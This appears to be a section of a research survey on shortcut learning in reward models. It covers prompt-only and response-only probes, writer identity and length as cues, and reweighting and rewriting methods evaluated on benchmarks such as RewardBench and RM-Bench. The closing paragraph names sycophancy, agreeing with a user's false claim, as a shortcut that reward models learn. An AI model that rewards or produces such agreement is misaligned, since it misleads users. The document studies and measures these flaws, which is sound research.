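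When a reward model scores the two responses in a preference pair, only the difference between the scores matters. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (2026) point out in *Poolwise* that adding the same amount to both scores changes neither the training loss nor the accuracy, even if the amount depends on the prompt. A prompt-only probe gives both responses the same score, so its loss is log 2, or 0.69, on every pair, and training cannot reduce it. Its accuracy is 50 percent if ties count as half. Each preference label is therefore already a within-source comparison, because both responses answer the same prompt.

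Prompt-only probes become useful again when annotators rate each response separately and the ratings are compared across prompts, for example to keep the best 30 percent of a pool of responses. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski estimated how much of the variance in helpfulness ratings lies between prompts. The share was 0.26 in the HelpSteer dataset, so by the ceiling formula a prompt-only probe could reach a correlation of up to about 0.51. In HelpSteer2, its successor, the share was practically zero.

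On HelpSteer2, six reward models still had between-prompt shares of 0.34 to 0.64, and two prompted judges, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Haiku 5.5, had shares of 0.46 and 0.50. Much of the between-prompt share remained when the judges received the same generic instruction in place of every prompt, so that part must come from the responses.

These differences between prompts can still be useful. On HelpSteer, Modrzejewski and Radzikowski subtracted from each score the reward model's average score for other responses to the same prompt. The ranking within each prompt stayed the same, but the top 30 percent of the pool now had human ratings 0.07 to 0.33 points lower on a 0-to-4 scale. Someone who filters data across prompts would therefore select lower-rated responses if they removed everything that a prompt-only probe could predict.

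### What a response reveals on its own

For preference pairs, the informative probe takes only the responses as input. Like a candidate-only probe in translation, it has some legitimate evidence to use, including clumsy style, bad grammar, contradictions and some factual errors. "Sydney is the capital of Australia", for example, is false whatever the question was. But the probe can't assess relevance, because it has no access to the request. It can't detect that a perfect recipe for roast chicken is a bad answer to someone who asked for a vegetarian dinner.

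However, responses often repeat the question, which lets a probe reconstruct much of the prompt. For example, a response that begins with "The capital of Australia is" makes the question obvious. High accuracy without the prompt may therefore mean that annotators reward style, or just that the responses revealed the prompt.

Ordinary training does little to make a reward model use the prompt. Mao, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Reward Decomposition for Generalizable RLHF*, note that different examples typically contain different pairs of responses, so a model can reduce its loss by scoring the responses alone. To counter this, they built a dataset in which each pair of responses appears twice, with opposite labels. In the second copy, the prompt also asks for a response that is as long or as short as possible, whichever makes the originally rejected response the right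 choice. Because each pair appears with both labels, a probe that sees only the responses cannot beat chance on this dataset.

When Mao and colleagues trained a full reward model on this data in the usual way, it mostly learned a preference about length, although it could have learned both preferences by reading the added instruction. It scored 46.4 percent on RewardBench, a standard test for reward models, while a model trained only on the original pairs scored 52.0 percent.

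Their remedy estimates how much of the gap between two scores is independent of the prompt. For each pair, they look for the number d that satisfies

average over prompts of σ( gap – d ) = ½

where the average gives more weight to prompts that were likely to produce these two responses. Training then postpones the pairs for which d is already large. This raised the result on the doubled data to 51.6 percent. On ordinary preference data, the method raised the RewardBench accuracy of a model with 8 billion parameters from 72 to 82 percent.

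### Accuracy with and without the prompt

The retained share needs a correction before it can be used with accuracies. Guessing gets half of all pairs right, so a worthless probe would "retain" 75 percent of an accuracy of 67 percent. Subtracting the chance level first avoids this:

retained share = ( partial-input accuracy – chance ) / ( full-input accuracy – chance )

Yang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Style over Substance*, trained a close counterpart of a candidate-only probe. They used EmoPrefer, a dataset in which annotators watch a video clip and choose the better of two descriptions of the emotions in it. The video corresponds to the source. One judge received only the descriptions, while another of the same size also received video frames and sound. On 1,625 pairs, the text-only judge scored 66.5 and the full judge 66.8, on an F1 measure where guessing gives about 50. The retained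 share, which is the text-only judge's gain over guessing divided by the full judge's, is about 98 percent.

In *Reward Models Identify Consistency, Not Causality*, Xu, Dong and colleagues (2025) instead deleted the question from the input of finished reward models for mathematics. These models predict whether a solution is correct, not which one annotators prefer. A language model wrote 8 or 16 solutions to each problem, and the reward model chose one. The table gives the percentage of problems solved, averaged over four benchmarks, with "no selection" as the chance level:

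| Reward model | No selection | Full input | Question deleted | Wrong question | Retained share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork 1.5B, 16 solutions | 64.4 | 66.5 | 66.1 | 65.4 | 81% |
| Skywork 7B, 16 solutions | 64.4 | 67.4 | 67.2 | 64.7 | 93% |
| Llama 8B, scores whole solutions, 8 solutions | 24.8 | 35.2 | 32.2 | 24.0 | 71% |
| Llama 8B, scores each step, 8 solutions | 24.8 | 33.0 | 31.1 | 23.2 | 77% |

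These results give a lower bound on how well correctness can be predicted from the solution alone, because a reward model with a blank question has only the solution to use. A probe trained without the questions might do better. Deleting an input from a finished model is, however, weak evidence of how the model normally works. The shares for the Skywork models are imprecise, because selection improved the results by only two or three points in the first place.

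The Llama models do react when the question and solution conflict. When Xu and colleagues paired the solutions with questions from other problems, the Llama models became useless for selecting solutions. A blank question probably does less harm because a worked solution repeats the numbers and the goal of the problem.

A probe can also remove part of the response. *Shallow Preference Signals* (2025) reports that training reward models on only the first 50 or 40 percent of each response had minimal effect on RewardBench accuracy. For these datasets, the rest of the response apparently adds little information about the label.

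A probe that scores each response separately can still use information about the prompt. In *Reading Human Preference from Looped Transformer Internal States* (2026), a simple classifier used a language model's internal representation of one response at a time and picked the preferred response about 61 percent of the time. The language model had also read the preceding conversation, so the representation could contain information about the prompt.

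### Swapping the prompt or the response

Mao and colleagues also replaced prompts with others from the same dataset. The gap between the two responses' scores stayed centred on its original value, which they interpret as neglect of the prompt. This test has the same weakness as Huang and colleagues' swapped-source test, because a reward model could lower both scores for irrelevance without changing the gap.

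Modrzejewski and Radzikowski tested five reward models on HelpSteer2. Replacing the prompt with a random wrong one lowered the average score by 1.1 to 3.7 standard deviations. Between 88 and 99 percent of responses scored higher with their own prompt than with any of four wrong ones, compared with 20 percent by chance. Even prompts that asked for something else on a related topic lowered the scores by 1.1 to 2.6 standard deviations. These reward models were much more sensitive to a mismatch than COMET was, but recognising an irrelevant response is easier than choosing between two relevant ones.

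A different swap tests whether a judge relies only on the prompt used to generate the music. *What Do Audio-Language Judges of Generated Music Listen For?* (2026) replaces the clip played to a prompted judge with another generated from the same prompt, then compares the judge's score with expert ratings of both clips. The score should follow the rating of the clip played if the judge uses the audio, but the two ratings should predict the score about equally well if the judge relies only on the prompt.

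Modrzejewski and Radzikowski adapted this idea to text. On HelpSteer, every model's score for a response was related to the human rating of another response to the same prompt, even after controlling for the response's own rating. Some prompts do get better responses than others, so using the prompt to help score a response can be a reasonable way to deal with uncertainty, as using source difficulty can be for a metric.

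### The writer as a shortcut

The text-only judge in the EmoPrefer study might have done well for legitimate reasons. To investigate, Yang and colleagues trained a logistic regression on only the length of each description and the name of the AI system that wrote it.

| Predictor | All pairs | Pairs of similar length | Pairs won by the system with the worse record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 56.1 | 40.0 | 18.8 |
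| Writer | 65.5 | 63.6 | 6.5 |
| Length and writer | 65.8 | 64.4 | 9.8 |
| Text-only judge | 66.5 | 65.6 | 20.4 |
| Judge with video and sound | 66.8 | 65.3 | 27.5 |
| Same type of judge, not fine-tuned | 64.3 | 64.8 | 36.5 |

Knowing which systems wrote the two descriptions was almost as useful for predicting which description would win as reading them and watching the video. Seven systems wrote the descriptions, with win rates from 32 to 79 percent, and every pair compared two different systems. The judges did not receive the systems' names, but a classifier based on word frequencies could identify the system 99.5 percent of the time, so the judges could have learned to recognise the systems too.

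The last column covers the 552 pairs in which annotators preferred the system that usually loses. A judge that ignored which system produced each output should do about as well on these pairs as on others, but the judge with video and sound did much worse than guessing. The column probably exaggerates the problem, because only one annotator labeled each pair and mistaken labels are likely to be more common among these pairs.

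A system may also have earned its good record by describing emotions more accurately. The judge that was not fine-tuned never saw the preference labels, yet it preferred the system with the better record in 64 percent of these 552 pairs. Yang and colleagues think it shares the annotators' taste in style, but it could also have recognised better descriptions. The scores are not enough to tell which explanation is right, or whether a judge checked the descriptions against the video.

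Yang and colleagues tried to remove the writer's influence during training by forcing a text-only reward model's scores to be nearly uncorrelated with length and the writers' records, but the model's result fell to 50.5. As with the adversarial training of translation metrics, this may have removed real quality differences along with the shortcut. They recommend balancing the data instead, so that the two systems in every pairing win equally often. The writer's name then no longer predicts the label, and the dataset can still include responses from different systems.

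Judges that read both responses together can also learn to use the order of the responses as a shortcut. When Yang and colleagues trained a judge with only one order, it scored 79.7 with one order at test time and 30.9 with the other. They therefore trained and tested their main judges with both orders.

### Baselines with a single feature

Many researchers check preference data with one simple feature, usually length. This check is easy to run and interpret, but a low result rules out only that feature. *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) found that length, sentiment and politeness each had only a limited influence on preference. In EmoPrefer, length alone scored 56.1, which looks fairly harmless, but the writer's identity scored 65.5. Restricting the test to pairs of similar length barely weakened the identity cue. A probe trained on the full text of the responses can find such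 patterns even if nobody listed them in advance.

Some tasks have no prompt to remove. For example, *IDEAREWARD* (Xin, Xu and colleagues, 2026) trains reward models whose only input is a research idea. A response-only probe would then be identical to the full model, so researchers have to use cruder features, such as length or whether a person wrote the idea.

Their results suggest that authorship deserves such a test. Two experts chose the better idea in each of 50 pairs, with one idea written by a person and the other by a language model. Eight general reward models agreed with the experts on only 8 to 41 percent of these pairs. Reversing the choices of the model that scored 8 percent would match the experts on 92 percent of the pairs. The same model was right on 70 percent of the pairs in which language models had written both ideas. It probably preferred a feature typical of machine-written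 text that the experts did not prefer.

The two versions of the IdeaReward model scored 98 and 100 percent on pairs with one human and one machine-written idea, but only 67 to 72 percent on pairs of ideas taken from research papers. Their training data included pairs of human and machine-written ideas, so they may have learned to recognise both human authorship and good ideas. Testing a classifier trained only to distinguish human from machine text would show what score is possible from authorship alone.

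*Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao et al., 2026) avoids differences between writers by having Gemini 3 Flash write both responses. The model wrote the chosen response using a list of what a particular user wanted, and had to avoid those points in the rejected one. These different instructions could still leave traces in the wording, much as the instructions to crowd workers did in natural language inference. Ma and colleagues report that further analyses found no stylistic shortcut a model could exploit.

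Their main results are also a partial-input test, because the reward models did not receive the user's profile. Gemini 3 Flash still chose correctly in 72 to 76 percent of cases, depending on the subject. Ma and colleagues attribute this to overlap between what individuals want and what people generally like. Their human ratings support this, because annotators also rated the rejected responses 0.4 to 0.7 points less helpful on a five-point scale. A model meant to personalise its judgments should therefore have to beat 72 to 76 percent, rather than the 50 percent expected by chance.

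### Finding features and rewriting responses

Software can search for more features than a researcher would think of. In *UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026), a language model proposes surface patterns as small programs that return true or false for any text. The method keeps a pattern if it is significantly associated with a label in one part of the data and again in another. It then rewrites examples to remove the pattern while preserving the meaning, and measures whether a classifier's prediction changes.

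On MultiNLI, this confirmed that BERT relied on nine of ten patterns and RoBERTa on only six, although both had trained on the same data. On RewardBench2's preference data, Ravuru and Srivastava ran the search and statistical tests but not the rewriting, so they did not test whether any reward model uses the patterns they found.

Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *DynaCF*, use rewriting during training. Simple rules shorten the chosen response, strip its formatting, remove repetition or make its tone more neutral. Let m be the chosen response's score minus the rejected one's, and m′ the same difference after a rewrite. The sensitivity s and the training weight w of the pair are

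s = average of |m – m′| + μ × share of rewrites that reverse the preference

w = max( 0.1, 1 – s )

where μ sets the penalty for reversals. If the only rewrite reduces the difference from 2.0 to 1.4, s is 0.6 and the pair gets a weight of 0.4.

The method helped most on the hard part of RM-Bench, a test where surface cues are often misleading. Accuracy there rose from 41.3 to 50.0 percent for a 4-billion-parameter model and from 49.8 to 54.4 percent for an 8-billion-parameter model. Accuracy on the easy part hardly changed. The smaller model's 50 percent is no better than guessing, so training had stopped the cues from misleading it but had not taught it to judge the hard pairs.

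Calculating the weights once before training lowered the smaller model's accuracy on the hard part to 38.5 percent. A reward model that has not yet learned a shortcut cannot be used to identify the examples that will teach it one. Behnke and colleagues avoided this problem in their work on translation by taking their weights from a separate, trained probe.

The rules in *DynaCF* cover only known features and alter only the chosen response. A rewritten chat response needs to keep only about 55 percent of the original words, so the rules may also remove useful content, in which case a lower score can be correct.

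### Differences from translation

Shortcuts are harder to separate from quality in preference data than in WMT data. A dozen or more systems translate every WMT source, so researchers can subtract the average for each source and each system. A preference dataset often has only two responses per prompt, from models that vary from one prompt to the next. A preference label also doesn't record how much better the chosen response was, so a trivial difference counts as much as a serious error.

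The highest achievable accuracy is also often unknown. If annotators frequently disagree, a response-only probe and a full-input judge may get similar results because the labels are too noisy for the extra information to improve accuracy. However, more reliable labels do not remove shortcuts. An older version of EmoPrefer contains only pairs on which three annotators agreed, but those pairs compare just two systems, and length alone and the writer's identity alone each scored 79.7 on them.

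A response-only probe also misses shortcuts that depend on both the prompt and the response. Ye, Zheng and Zhang (2025), in *Rectifying Shortcut Behaviors in Preference-based Reward Learning*, include sycophancy, the tendency to agree with the user, among the shortcuts that reward models learn. The probe can detect flattering phrases, but not whether the response agrees with a false claim in the prompt. To test for sycophancy, one could train a probe on only the opinion the user expressed and whether the response agreed with it.
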